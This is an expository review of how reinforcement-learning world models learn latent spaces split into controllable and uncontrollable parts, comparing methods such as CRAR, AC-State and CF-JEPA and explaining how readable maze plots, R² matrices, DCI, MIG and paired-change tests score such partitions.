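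The stop-gradient involves a trade-off. Knowing whether a wall is directly next to the agent helps predict the next move. Whether one is there depends on both the walls and the agent's position, so without the stop-gradient, L_c may train the encoder to mix the two in zᵘ. That would explain the better predictions and less readable walls in the table.

Pixel reconstruction trains the latent vector to contain enough information to redraw the picture. This prevents complete collapse, since one constant vector can't produce many different pictures. But moving the agent one square changes only a few of the 2,304 pixels, and the reconstruction loss doesn't require the latent vectors before and after the move to be far apart. If they are very close, predicting no change already gives a small error, so T_c gets little training signal about what the actions do.

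These comparisons used no numerical score. Kooi and colleagues say that a person had to inspect the plotted latent states to find the right settings. Their tuning therefore selected for latent spaces that were readable, but not necessarily cleanly partitioned.

### Guessing the action from two states

Many earlier methods find controllable features with an inverse model, which guesses the action from the states before and after it. The reasoning is simple: to tell which way the agent went, the latent vector has to record the things that the action changed. Kooi and colleagues tried this by replacing L_c with the error of a network that guesses

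â = I(zᶜ, zᶜ′, zᵘ).

The resulting zᶜ had no readable structure. The same agent position could also produce different values of zᶜ, so the separation from zᵘ was less precise, and a Q-network trained on this encoder performed poorly. An inverse model also can't predict future states, so it doesn't help with planning.

Kooi and colleagues explain the failure with the example of an agent in a dead end whose only exit is to the left. Trying to go up, down or right leaves the picture unchanged. The inverse model then receives two identical states, so the best it can do is assign each of these three actions a probability of one third, even with information about where the walls are. A forward model receives the action as input, so it can correctly predict that the agent will stay where it is.

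The example is right about the inverse model's accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain the poor latent space. No encoder can reveal which of three blocked moves the agent tried, so that part of the error is the same for all encoders and doesn't favour a bad one over a good one. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, make a similar point about their own method, noting that the model usually can't predict the action perfectly, but the action still carries information about how two states are related.

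A more basic problem is that a single step shows which way the agent moved but not where it was. For example, an encoder could label the seven squares of a straight corridor 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. A step to the right always changes the label from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 1. A step to the left does the opposite, and a blocked move leaves the label unchanged. An inverse model can therefore recover every unblocked move, even though the encoder gives the same label to both ends of the corridor and to the middle. Lamb and colleagues give the same counterexample with six states in a circle. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) calls this merging of different states over-abstraction.

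In the random maze, the contrastive loss would push merged squares apart, so an exact merger of this kind is unlikely. But inverse prediction still does little to make the encoder arrange the squares as a floor plan. Forward prediction probably encourages that arrangement, because a small network learns more easily when a step to the right changes the latent representation in much the same way everywhere.

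### Looking several steps ahead

Multi-step inverse models handle the corridor by comparing states that are further apart. From the middle square, three steps left take the agent to one end and three steps right take it to the other. Under the repeating labels, both trips start at 1 and finish at 1, so a model that predicts the first action from these labels can't distinguish them. To lower the prediction error, the encoder has to give the two ends different labels.

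Efroni and colleagues developed an early version with a mathematical guarantee. Their algorithm builds a set of paths, which are fixed sequences of actions from the start, one action at a time. It trains a classifier to predict from the final picture which path led there. If the classifier can't distinguish two paths, the algorithm treats them as ending in the same state and discards one. In a dead end, for example, a path that finishes with a blocked "up" and one that finishes with a blocked "right" lead to the same picture. A single-step model fails because of this ambiguity, but this algorithm uses it to identify redundant paths. The guarantee requires nearly deterministic movement and a nearly fixed starting state.

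Lamb and colleagues removed the need to return to a fixed start. Their method, AC-State, takes two observations that are k steps apart, with k drawn at random up to a maximum K, and predicts only the first action:

L = −log P(a | f(s), f(s₊ₖ), k).

Here f is the encoder and s₊ₖ is the observation k steps after s. An encoder that kept the entire observation would also do well on this loss, so AC-State adds a bottleneck that favours the smallest set of distinct latent states. The bottleneck discards anything that doesn't help predict the action, such as a television in the background.

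In the AC-State robot experiment, an arm moved at random among nine positions in a 3 by 3 grid, with virtual walls blocking some moves. It moved in front of a television, flashing lights and people walking past. After six hours and 14,000 samples, a network could identify the arm's true position 99.83% of the time from the AC-State code, compared with 86.75% for a single-step inverse model. The single-step model's errors came mainly from over-abstraction, because it had merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts.

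*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) qualifies the guarantee by showing that the maximum K may have to be much larger than Lamb and colleagues assumed, and that in some environments no K is large enough. For example, if every action moves an agent to a neighbouring square on a chessboard, the colour of its square alternates with each step. From a given start, the agent can never reach a black square and a white square in the same number of steps, so predicting the first action may never require the encoder to distinguish them.

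Levine and colleagues solve this by adding a forward loss, which trains the encoder so that the current latent state and action determine the next latent state. In a maze built to have such a repeating pattern, their method produced an encoder good enough for planning in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. They also note that AC-State should work if the agent can stay in place in at least one state. An agent that runs into a wall stays in place, so ordinary mazes don't have this particular problem.

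Multi-step models are therefore a good answer to the blocked-agent argument for a single, fixed maze, but the random maze is harder. These guarantees all assume that the uncontrollable part of the world never affects the controllable part, and walls affect where the agent can go. Lamb and colleagues handle obstacles by counting them as part of the state that matters for control. In the random maze, this would put the walls and the agent's position into the same code, which the partition is supposed to prevent. It would also break another assumption, that the agent can reach any such state from any other, because no sequence of moves leads from one maze into another. Kooi and colleagues tested only a single-step inverse model, so it is not known how well a multi-step version would do in their setting.

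Inverse models also depend on how the agent behaved during data collection. Lamb and colleagues' theory requires actions that don't depend on the irrelevant part of the scene. Otherwise, a distractor can help predict the action. For example, a passing cloud would be a useful clue if the agent tended to go left whenever one appeared. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) finds that a multi-step inverse method is still vulnerable to distractors that vary with the things the agent influences. Its own method randomises the choice of actions, which breaks the link between actions and distractors.

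### Combining forward and inverse prediction

Work from 2026 mostly combines the two kinds of prediction. Ivashkov and colleagues train a world model with a forward loss and a single-step inverse loss, relying on the inverse loss to prevent collapse. A constant encoder gives the inverse model the same input every time, so its best guess is the average action. For actions spread evenly between −1 and 1, this leaves an average squared error of 1/3 per coordinate, which the model can reduce only if the latent states differ.

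This worked even in a world with two rooms separated by a wall, where a linear probe recovered the agent's position with an R² of 1.000. The inverse model may have failed in the random maze because Kooi and colleagues had removed the forward loss from zᶜ, or because their mazes varied much more. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may fail when different actions have the same visible effect. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) extends the inverse loss over several steps by reconstructing the whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states.

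But these models have no separate part for what the agent can't control. When Ivashkov and colleagues added a second dot that moved at random, the encoder ignored it. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested an inverse loss on data from random actions, in an environment with a feature that the agent needed but couldn't influence. The paper reports a retention score of only 0.52 for that feature and concludes that inverse prediction fails in such cases. A maze agent trained this way could lose track of a moving key.

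*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) is the recent work most similar to the two-part method. It divides a latent vector of 192 numbers into 128 controllable and 64 uncontrollable ones. As in the maze method, one forward model receives the action and the other doesn't. An inverse model predicts the action from the controllable part. To prevent collapse, *CF-JEPA* uses a term called SIGReg instead of a contrastive loss. SIGReg pushes the latent vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction.

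Two differences affect what the labels mean. The forward model for the controllable part doesn't receive the uncontrollable part, so in a random maze the walls would have to be in the controllable part for the model to predict blocked moves. Byrd and colleagues state that they assume the uncontrollable part never affects the controllable one. Their adversary also works in the other direction. It is trained to predict the action from the uncontrollable part, which removes controllable information from that part, but no adversary removes background information from the controllable part. They trained a decoder to redraw pictures from the controllable part, and its output showed a robot arm clearly. However, the test pictures contained no distractors, so this can't establish that the controllable part leaves distractors out.

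Dividing the latent space made the model more resistant to collapse. In one task, a planner had to move a thin two-jointed arm to a target while two coloured rectangles slid along the edges of the picture. It succeeded in 48% of trials with the divided latent space, 10% with the method of Ivashkov and colleagues and 7% with a model that used SIGReg on an undivided latent vector. Without the rectangles, the divided model did worst, at 61%, compared with 66% for the method of Ivashkov and colleagues and 86% for the SIGReg model.

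Byrd and colleagues also measured collapse directly with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance of the latent vectors along one of their main directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line, and it equals the number of directions if the variation is evenly spread. The rectangles reduced it from 42.3 to 12.9 for the divided model, from 48.2 to 2.2 for the undivided one with SIGReg, and from 3.7 to 1.0 for the method of Ivashkov and colleagues. A designer can compute this number without knowing the true variables, which makes it a convenient check during training. It won't reveal whether the information is in the right part.

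In another task, pushing a block, the divided model succeeded 87% of the time with the moving rectangles and 78% without them. Byrd and colleagues suggest that without the rectangles, the scene contained nothing uncontrollable, but SIGReg still forced the uncontrollable part to hold something, so information about the block ended up there, where the planner could not use it. Probes on the controllable part support this explanation. When training included the rectangles, R² was 0.10 higher for the block's position and 0.07 higher for its angle. The model trained with rectangles also kept its 87% success rate when they were removed from the test.

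## What plots of small mazes and games show

Kooi and colleagues took their contrastive loss from CRAR (Combined Reinforcement via Abstract Representations), an earlier agent whose latent space was not partitioned but could already be plotted as a readable picture of a maze. This line of work ran from about 2018 to 2022 and used very small environments. Its plots are still the most direct evidence that a person can read a latent space by eye, but the way the researchers obtained them limits what they prove.

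### A floor plan from random moves

François-Lavet, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations*, trained one encoder on the errors of both a Q-network and a world model, which each received its latent vector. The simplest test was a single 48-by-48-pixel maze with no reward, so only the forward loss and the terms that prevent collapse had any effect. The training data were 5,000 transitions from an agent moving at random. The latent vector had two numbers, so each state could be plotted as a point, and together the points reproduced the layout of the maze.

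For comparison, François-Lavet and colleagues ran t-SNE directly on pictures of every possible state of the maze. t-SNE is a standard method for plotting high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and it tries to keep similar items close together. Its plot of the maze states had no meaningful layout.

This is because two pictures of the same maze differ only in the two squares where the agent stands, as long as the drawing of the agent fits inside one square. Pictures of the agent in neighbouring squares differ as much as pictures of it in opposite corners, so pixel similarity carries no information about the layout. Transitions contain this information because they record which squares are one move apart. The comparison therefore shows the value of learning from transitions, but not that CRAR is better than other methods that use them.

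A little algebra explains why the result looks like a floor plan. Suppose the world model learns that "right" adds the same vector u to the latent state wherever the way is clear, and "up" adds the vector v. If the agent starts at z₀, the square m steps to the right and n steps up lies at

z₀ + m·u + n·v.

These points form a grid, although it may be slanted, rotated or mirrored. Ivashkov and colleagues observed this in their world with one movable dot. Each action became a nearly constant shift in their forward model, although no loss enforced this.

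The same algebra implies that distance on the plot can differ from the number of moves the agent needs. Two squares on either side of a wall block are two grid steps apart on the plot, even if the agent needs ten moves to get from one to the other. A dot close to the cross therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has nearly reached the key.

François-Lavet and colleagues also trained on data from which they had removed every move into the top part of the maze. The plot then lacked that part, but the world model could still predict moves into the empty area. They suggested using such gaps to guide exploration. Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau did this in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration* (2020) by rewarding the agent for reaching latent points far from those it had already visited. One of their mazes contained a key, and they represented each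 of its states with three numbers. In the plot, the states with and without the key formed two separate groups, so a viewer can see whether the agent has picked up the key. Each group also preserved the agent's relative positions.

### Tying an action to an axis

CRAR has an optional loss for designers who want a particular axis to have a particular meaning. The designer chooses a direction v(a) for an action a, and training adds

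L = −cos(Δ, v(a)),

where Δ is the change that the world model predicts after that action. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree and 0 when they are at right angles. If the chosen direction is (1, 0), a predicted change of (0.2, 0.2) gives a loss of −0.71, and a change of (0.3, 0) gives the minimum of −1. In the maze, François-Lavet and colleagues used this direction for one of the four actions, so that the action increased the first latent number.

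This removes some of the freedom to rotate the plot, but the cosine ignores the length of the change. When a wall blocks the agent, the correct prediction is no change, yet a tiny predicted step in the chosen direction would give a loss close to −1. The cosine also depends only on changes, so a constant offset doesn't affect it. For example, the first number could be 0.04 higher in every state of one maze than in another.

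François-Lavet and colleagues used the same loss in Catcher, a game in which a paddle catches a falling ball. The image is 36 by 36 pixels, and the latent vector has three numbers. At each step, the agent moves the paddle three pixels left or right, and the ball falls three pixels. They assigned the directions (1, 1) and (−1, 1) to the two actions, so the first number rises or falls depending on the action, and the second rises at every step regardless. A viewer can read the paddle's position from the first axis and how far the ball has fallen from the second.

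This is close to a partition into controllable and uncontrollable parts, except that the designer specified it by hand. The agent caught every ball after 50,000 training steps. However, the ball could start only at the far left or the far right, so the third number had to distinguish only two cases. The plot can't show how the encoder would represent a ball that could start anywhere.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that the added loss makes the representation interpretable. François-Lavet and colleagues were more careful, writing that interpretability in this context "could mean" that some actions distinctly affect a few features.

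### Four mazes, a falling ball and 25 million layouts

Kooi and colleagues replaced the hand-chosen directions with the two-part training objective and tested it in three environments.

| Environment | Controllable part | Uncontrollable part | What a viewer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fixed mazes | 2 numbers | 1 number | The agent's square, and which of the four mazes it is in |
| Catcher | 2 numbers | 6 by 6 grid | The paddle's position, and the ball's position |
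| Random mazes | 2 numbers | 6 by 6 grid | The agent's square, and the layout of the walls |

The four mazes allow only 119 different observations, or about 30 squares per maze. With three latent numbers, every observation fits into one three-dimensional plot. The two controllable numbers give the agent's position, and the uncontrollable number separates the mazes, so the same square in two mazes should differ only along that axis. But a single number can only identify the maze, not show its walls, and a viewer needs a list matching values to mazes to interpret it. The plot also provides no evidence about a fifth maze.

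Catcher is the only one of the three in which the uncontrollable part has to change during an episode. One of the two controllable numbers is enough to represent the paddle's position, which makes leakage fairly easy to see. Without leakage, each paddle position gives one point, and the points lie along a single curve. If the ball affects the controllable part, the same paddle position gives several points and the curve spreads into a band. The plot showed some leakage until Kooi and colleagues added the adversary.

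The random mazes are the most convincing case. More than 25 million layouts are possible, and the training buffer contained about 1,000 of them, so a new maze has at most about a 1 in 25,000 chance of having been in the buffer. An encoder that had only memorised its training mazes would be useless in almost every new one. A viewer can recognise the walls by comparing the 6 by 6 grid with the picture, without a list of codes.

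The network's architecture may explain part of this readability. In CRAR's version of the random mazes, the encoder used only convolutional layers, which keep nearby parts of a picture together, so their output tends to resemble a shrunken picture. A 48-pixel picture with 6-pixel squares has 8 by 8 squares, of which 6 by 6 are inside the outer wall. Kooi and colleagues chose a grid of that same size. But the architecture isn't enough by itself, because the grid lost almost all its readable structure when they removed residual prediction.

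Kooi and colleagues also tried a 32-dimensional variant and used t-SNE to plot it in two dimensions. This is more reasonable than running t-SNE on raw pictures, because a trained encoder can place states that are one move apart close together. The plot can show whether neighbouring squares stay neighbours or whether the states form separate groups. However, its axes have no meaning, so it can't show which of the 32 numbers holds the agent's column, and the distances between groups are unreliable.

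### What the returns add

To check whether the readable latent space kept the information needed for the task, Kooi and colleagues trained agents to reach the key in the random mazes. They froze the partitioned encoder, which had learned without reward, and trained a Q-network on its output. For comparison, they trained an encoder and Q-network together from the reward, using double deep Q-learning (DDQN). DDQN reduces overestimation of action values by choosing the best next action with the current network and taking that action's value from an older copy.

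The frozen encoder performed about as well as the end-to-end DDQN agent. An encoder trained by inverse prediction did poorly. Planning three steps ahead in the controllable part of the partitioned latent space did better than DDQN.

The end-to-end agent did well even though its latent space was unreadable, because its return depends only on the actions it chooses. Mixing position with walls doesn't have to reduce reward, as the example of p + w and p − w showed. Researchers can therefore use return to detect that an encoder has lost information or stored it in a form that is hard to use, but not to distinguish a readable latent space from a scrambled one.

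The frozen encoder's result shows that making the latent space readable reduced the return little, if at all, in this task. The key always lay in the same area, so the result provides no evidence about whether the latent vector recorded it. The return also doesn't show whether the Q-network used the two parts as their labels suggest. Testing that requires an intervention.

### Planning inside one part

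CRAR's planner shows how looking ahead works. For each action, the world model predicts the next latent state and the reward, and then continues from that state. The estimated value at depth d is

Q^d(z, a) = r̂ + γ · max Q^(d−1)(ẑ′, a′),

where r̂ and ẑ′ are the predicted reward and next latent state, and Q⁰ is the Q-network's own estimate. The planner adds the estimates for all depths from 0 to D and chooses the action with the largest sum.

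A partition reduces the computation needed for planning. With four actions and a depth of 3, a complete search predicts 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 future states. An undivided latent vector of the size used in the random mazes has 38 numbers, so the world model would predict 84 × 38 = 3,192 numbers. If the walls and key stay still, a planner can keep the 36 uncontrollable numbers fixed and predict only the two controllable ones for each state, or 168 numbers in total. Even if the uncontrollable part changed on its own, the planner would need to predict it only once per future step, because it would be the same for every sequence of actions.

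The higher return can't be attributed to the partition alone. DDQN had no world model, so the comparison changes both the representation and the way the agent chooses actions. CRAR, which has an undivided latent space, also benefited from planning. François-Lavet and colleagues trained it on 200,000 random steps from about 500 mazes, each with three keys. It learned more from this data when it combined the Q-network with planning to a depth of 1, 3 or 6 than when it used either the Q-network or the world model alone. With 500,000 steps, planning was no longer crucial. Measuring the partition's contribution to the return would require running the same planner on an undivided latent space trained with otherwise similar losses.

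### How the researchers obtained the plots

The designers knew what a good plot should look like before they trained the encoder. Two controllable numbers suit an agent on a flat grid, and a 6 by 6 grid suits the walls. Tao and colleagues said they tried to pick the smallest latent space that could still hold the dynamics "as we understand them". This is sensible when the aim is efficient exploration, but a small latent space also excludes much of the information that could have made the plot confusing. The designer of a robot usually doesn't know how small the latent space can be.

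Kooi and colleagues also tuned their settings by eye, without a readability score. If only one training run in ten produced a readable plot, someone who tried twenty settings and inspected each result would still have an 88% chance of finding at least one. The published plot would be genuine, but a reader who trained the same kind of encoder on a new environment would usually get an unreadable one. The true success rate may be much higher than one in ten, but readers can't determine it from selected plots.

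Selection can't explain the floor plans, however. If an encoder assigned 30 squares to 30 points of a grid at random, only 8 of the roughly 2.7 × 10³² possible arrangements would be correct, counting rotated and mirrored versions, so no realistic search would find one by luck. The plots therefore show that these losses can organise a latent space around the agent's position and the walls. They don't show how often this happens, how much it depends on hand-tuning, or whether small amounts of leakage remain.

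The colours on many plots also come from the simulator. François-Lavet and colleagues coloured the states by the agent's location in the maze, and Tao and colleagues coloured them by whether the agent had the key. Without the colours, a viewer could still recognise a floor plan from its shape, but would see Tao and colleagues' two groups of states without knowing that the key separates them. Someone inspecting an agent in an unfamiliar environment would have to work out what such groups represent.

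Retraining with a different random seed can also change the plots. The number that held the agent's column may now hold its row, or "right" may decrease a number that it used to increase. This can happen because the contrastive loss depends only on distances, which stay the same when the axes swap or change sign, and the prediction networks can adapt to either change. The change is harmless to someone who looks at the new plot, but anyone who wants to edit "the column number" in every version of an agent has to check the label again after each training run.

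### Newer versions and larger models

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends these ideas to other environments instead of repeating the random-maze experiment, and some of it avoids the weaknesses of the early plots. In *From Pixels to Factors*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025) trained latent variables to match the things that single actions can change, by comparing the result of each action with what happens when the agent does nothing. They tested the method in small pixel worlds, including a taxi grid, four connected rooms and a maze with a door and key. They measured how well each latent variable predicted each true variable and averaged the results over five seeds, so one lucky run is less likely to determine the conclusion.

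Ivashkov and colleagues reduced the need to choose the size of the latent space in advance. They gave the encoder a latent space of 64 numbers to represent a dot whose position needs only two. After training, nearly all the variation lay along two directions, and plotting the encodings along them gave an almost square grid, rotated relative to the true axes and slightly distorted near the edges.

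They then changed the number of dots. Two dots that moved independently produced four main directions, and two that always moved together produced two. A scene with two independent dots, a linked pair and a dot that moved outside the agent's control produced six, because the encoder left out the uncontrolled dot. These counts match the number of independent movements the agent could control. The experiment is good evidence that a readable grid doesn't depend on a two-number latent space, but its world is simpler than the mazes and its latent space has no separate part for uncontrollable information.

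Researchers cannot put every state of a larger model on one plot, so Byrd and colleagues inspected CF-JEPA with decoded pictures. The robot arm was clear in the picture from the controllable part but only a blur in the one from the uncontrollable part. A decoder with no information about the arm's position would be expected to produce a blur, because averaging many possible positions keeps the pixel error low. But the blur could also mean that the uncontrollable part contains rough information about the arm.

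CF-JEPA plans only in the controllable part. It receives a picture of the goal, encodes it, and searches for actions that keep the predicted controllable state close to that of the goal:

C = Σ ‖ẑᶜ_k − zᶜ_goal‖,

where the sum runs over the predicted steps k. The planner tries 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds. It can therefore ignore moving rectangles at the edge of the picture, provided that they don't affect the controllable part. With 64 rectangles, it succeeded in 57% of trials of a block-pushing task, compared with 27% for the undivided model of Ivashkov and colleagues. With 32 rectangles in a two-room navigation task, the success rates were 82% and 46%.

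Success at a task can be a poor measure of what a latent space contains. In another task, a robot had to move a cube, and both models still did well with as many as 128 rectangles. Byrd and colleagues found that success didn't change even when they covered the whole scene or turned the camera away from the robot. The robot's controller could move its hand directly to a commanded position, so the planner needed only a usable encoding of the goal. The success rate was therefore almost no evidence of whether the encoder could detect the robot.

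They then tested a task where the model had to infer the robot's joint positions from the picture. When success meant getting within 6 centimetres of the goal, CF-JEPA scored 83% and the undivided model 79%. With a limit of 3 centimetres, the scores were 53% and 38%. The partition seems to have helped more when the task required precise information about the robot, although the results varied considerably between seeds.

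Jha and colleagues applied the four-group partition to a world model with 350 million parameters. Each group contains 1,024 numbers, too many to inspect one by one, so they showed the model the same sequence of events with two different backgrounds and measured where the latent vectors changed. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups, compared with 44% and 46% in equally large parts of the original latent space. The partition moved much of the background information into the intended groups, but the remaining 21% and 26% of the change fell in the groups labelled relevant.

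The partition also improved planning on average, but not in mazes with new layouts. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, the partitioned model scored between 0.02 and 0.12 below the original model in all three of these mazes. Its planner used all four groups, so these scores don't test planning with the controllable groups alone. Jha and colleagues also didn't test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions. Those groups receive the previous action as an input, so they could contain a copy of the action without representing what it changed.

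## Scoring a partition with known variables and with human readers

Kooi and colleagues judged their plots by eye, and another viewer might have preferred different settings. A simulator allows a more objective check because it stores the agent's column and row and the key's location. A tester can record these true values alongside the latent vector for thousands of states, then measure how well the latent vector predicts them.

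### One score for every pair

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues scored their latent variables this way. For every pair of a latent number and a true variable, they trained a small neural network, the regressor, to predict that variable from that latent number alone. The score for each pair is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the variable).

A regressor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a bad one can even score below 0 on new data.

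The scores form a matrix with a row for each latent number and a column for each variable. The invented values below are for a maze agent with a movable key. The controllable part is z₁ and z₂, and the uncontrollable part is z₃.

| | Agent's column | Agent's row | Key's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| z₂ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| z₃ | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Training doesn't fix the order of the latent numbers, so the tester first has to decide which one to compare with which variable. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total R². Here there are only six possible matchings. The one along the diagonal has the highest total, 2.45, and the next best has 1.45. With ten latent numbers there would be more than 3.6 million matchings, and the algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Taking the largest value first can miss the best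 matching. With rows (0.9, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.1), it would pick 0.9 and be left with 0.1, a total of 1.0, although the other matching gives 1.6.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues then reduced the matrix to two numbers. The first is the mean of the diagonal:

(0.95 + 0.80 + 0.70) / 3 ≈ 0.82.

The second is the mean of the largest off-diagonal value in each row:

(0.10 + 0.20 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.30.

An ideal result would be 1 and 0. Most of the 0.30 comes from z₃, which predicts the agent's column almost as well as the key's. This looks like leakage from one part of the partition into the other. But three latent numbers that each leaked 0.30 would give the same average, so a reader needs the whole matrix to see which ones leak.

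The matrix also tests whether variables are separated within each part, which a two-part partition does not guarantee. Suppose the controllable part holds c + r and c − r instead of the agent's column c and row r, and that c and r are independent and equally spread. Each latent number then predicts each variable with an R² of 0.5, so both summary scores are 0.5. These scores suggest a failure, even though the part holds only the agent's position. To score the partition itself, the tester should train each regressor on a whole part. The two numbers together predict c and r perfectly, and they should fail to predict the key. Liu and colleagues compared whole groups in this way.

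Whole-part regressors also use the latent numbers that the Hungarian matching leaves out. If there are more latent numbers than variables, some go unmatched, and a leak in one of those affects neither average.

### DCI and MIG

Papers on disentanglement often report two other scores, DCI and MIG. DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. As *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) sets out, it starts from a matrix of how important each latent number is for predicting each variable. Dividing row i by its sum gives a list of shares, Pᵢ, and the disentanglement of latent number i is

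Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ),

where H is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that its maximum is 1. Dᵢ is 1 if a latent number matters for only one variable, and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, so it falls when several latent numbers share one variable. Informativeness is the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole latent vector.

If we use the invented R² values as importances, z₁ has a disentanglement of 0.56, while z₂ and z₃ both have 0.25. The scores for z₂ and z₃ are equal even though the largest leak is 0.20 in z₂ and 0.60 in z₃, because entropy penalises the two modest leaks in z₂ about as much as the single big one in z₃. The big leak is probably worse for someone who wants to edit the key feature without moving the agent, so the off-diagonal score is more useful here.

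The mutual information gap (MIG) compares the two latent numbers that carry the most information about a variable. The gap is the difference between the two amounts, divided by the variable's entropy, and MIG is the average gap over all variables. For example, a column with eight equally likely values has an entropy of 3 bits. If one latent number carries 2.5 bits about it and the next best carries 1, the gap is (2.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5. MIG is good at detecting a variable encoded in several latent numbers, but it can miss a latent number that encodes two variables. If z₁ encoded both the column and the row, and the other latent numbers encoded neither, both gaps would be as large as possible.

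### How these scores go wrong

A first source of error is the size of the regressor. In the earlier example, position numbers are 0.04 higher in one maze than in another. If the two mazes are equally common and the agent is equally likely to be in any of six columns, a linear regressor that predicts the maze from this number gets an R² of about 0.0001. A regressor that uses the number's distance from the nearest whole number gets an R² of 1, so a tester could report either "no leakage" or "complete leakage" for the same encoder.

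Large regressors have the opposite problem when the environment is small. The four fixed mazes have only 119 different observations. A large enough network could memorise the right answer for each latent vector, and any encoder that gives each observation a different vector would then score highly. The regressor should therefore be tested on states it was not trained on.

*DCI-ES* (2022) deals with regressor size by adding a score called explicitness. The tester trains probes of increasing capacity and plots their error against capacity. Explicitness is one minus the normalised area under this curve, so it is highest when the simplest probe does as well as any other. For a partition, it would be sensible to plot this curve for the unwanted variables as well. Leakage still counts if only a large probe can find it, but the curve shows how hard it is to extract.

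Correlated variables cause a different kind of error. Suppose the test states come from a trained agent that usually ends up near the key, so the agent's column and the key's column tend to be similar. If their correlation were 0.77, a latent number that held only the key's column would still predict the agent's column with an R² of about 0.60. That is the value in the invented matrix, so z₃ might not leak at all.

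Every row of the matrix adds up to more than 1, which is a hint that something like this has happened. If the regressors were linear and the variables uncorrelated, no row could add up to more than 1, because each R² would be the share of the latent number's variance that one variable accounts for. Either the regressors fitted a nonlinear code, or the variables moved together in the test data.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues had this problem in their taxi environment, where the passenger can move only by riding in the taxi. They note that a perfect pair of scores is impossible in such an environment. In the extreme case, where the passenger is aboard in every test state, the two positions are the same and every score in that part of the matrix could be 1. One remedy is to compute the same matrix for the true variables against each other, which shows how large the off-diagonal values would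 be without leakage. Placing the agent and the key independently is better, where the simulator allows it.

Narrow test data can make a good encoder look bad. Suppose a regressor predicts the agent's column with a mean squared error of 0.25. If the agent visits six columns equally often, the variance is 2.92 and R² is 0.91. If the test episodes keep the agent in two neighbouring columns, the variance is 0.25 and R² is 0, although the predictions are no worse. Narrow data can also hide a fault. If all the test mazes have the same walls, wall information in the controllable part can't be detected from any score. If the key never moves, its position has zero variance and R² is undefined.

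### Changing one thing in the scene

A paired-change test avoids much of this trouble. The tester draws two pictures of the maze that differ in only one respect, such as the key's location, and passes both through the encoder. The difference between the two latent vectors shows which part responded. To put a number on it, the tester divides the change in each latent number by that number's usual spread, σᵢ, and computes the share of the total change that falls in a part P:

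share(P) = Σ_{i in P} (Δzᵢ / σᵢ)² / Σ_{all i} (Δzᵢ / σᵢ)².

Without the division, a latent number with a large range could dominate the result. The tester repeats the procedure for many starting scenes and for every variable of interest.

This test can settle the question about z₃. The tester moves the agent to another column and leaves the key where it is. If z₃ stays the same, the 0.60 came from the correlation in the test data. If it changes, the encoder stores the agent's position in z₃.

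The shares need a baseline, because a large part can account for most of the change just by being large. In the random mazes, 36 of the 38 latent numbers belong to the uncontrollable part. A change spread evenly over the whole vector would put 95% of the total there, so a result of 95% after moving a wall wouldn't show that the partition works. Jha and colleagues included such a baseline in their background test on CausalDreamer, which is a version of this method.

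A small share doesn't prove that information is absent either. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.04 was enough to reveal the maze, even though it was tiny compared with the spread of the agent's column. A tester who needs to rule out leakage should also train a probe to distinguish the two versions of the scene using only the part that was supposed to stay still.

The method also requires the tester to redraw the scene, which is easy in a maze but difficult with recordings from a real robot. The altered scene has to be possible too, since an encoder may give odd outputs for a key inside a wall. If a world model keeps information from earlier observations, changing one picture mid-episode makes the history inconsistent, so the tester has to redraw the whole sequence.

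A related test changes part of the latent vector and checks the effect on the output. Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) applied it to models of human skill in *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling*. They divided each racing driver's latent vector into slices for abilities such as vehicle handling and gaze control, swapped one slice for another driver's, and checked whether the predicted driving changed mainly in the matching features. Their method scored 0.93 on an index of how well targeted the changes were, compared with 0.78 for an ordinary autoencoder.

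Schrum and colleagues' results also show that two reasonable scores can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Their method includes such swaps in training. Removing them lowered the index only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.89, but lowered a second score from 3.25 to 1.24. The second score compares how well each slice predicts its own ability with how well it predicts the others. On a smaller baseball dataset, all seven methods scored between 0.13 and 0.15 on the first index, so it hardly distinguished them.

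### Can people use the labels?

All the scores so far measure how latent numbers relate to variables, and none tests whether a person can read the latent space. The most careful attempt to test this directly, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021), used images and curves instead of agents. It gave people a target picture and a set of sliders, one for each latent number. When someone moved a slider, a decoder immediately redrew the current picture, and the task was to make it match the target. Ross and colleagues expected people to do this faster and more reliably if they understood what each slider did.

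The study used two artificial datasets with five known variables each. dSprites contains simple figures that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Sinelines contains curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave, and its variables are slope, intercept, amplitude, frequency and phase. Participants had to reach 90% agreement with the target, but could skip a question after actively trying for 30 seconds.

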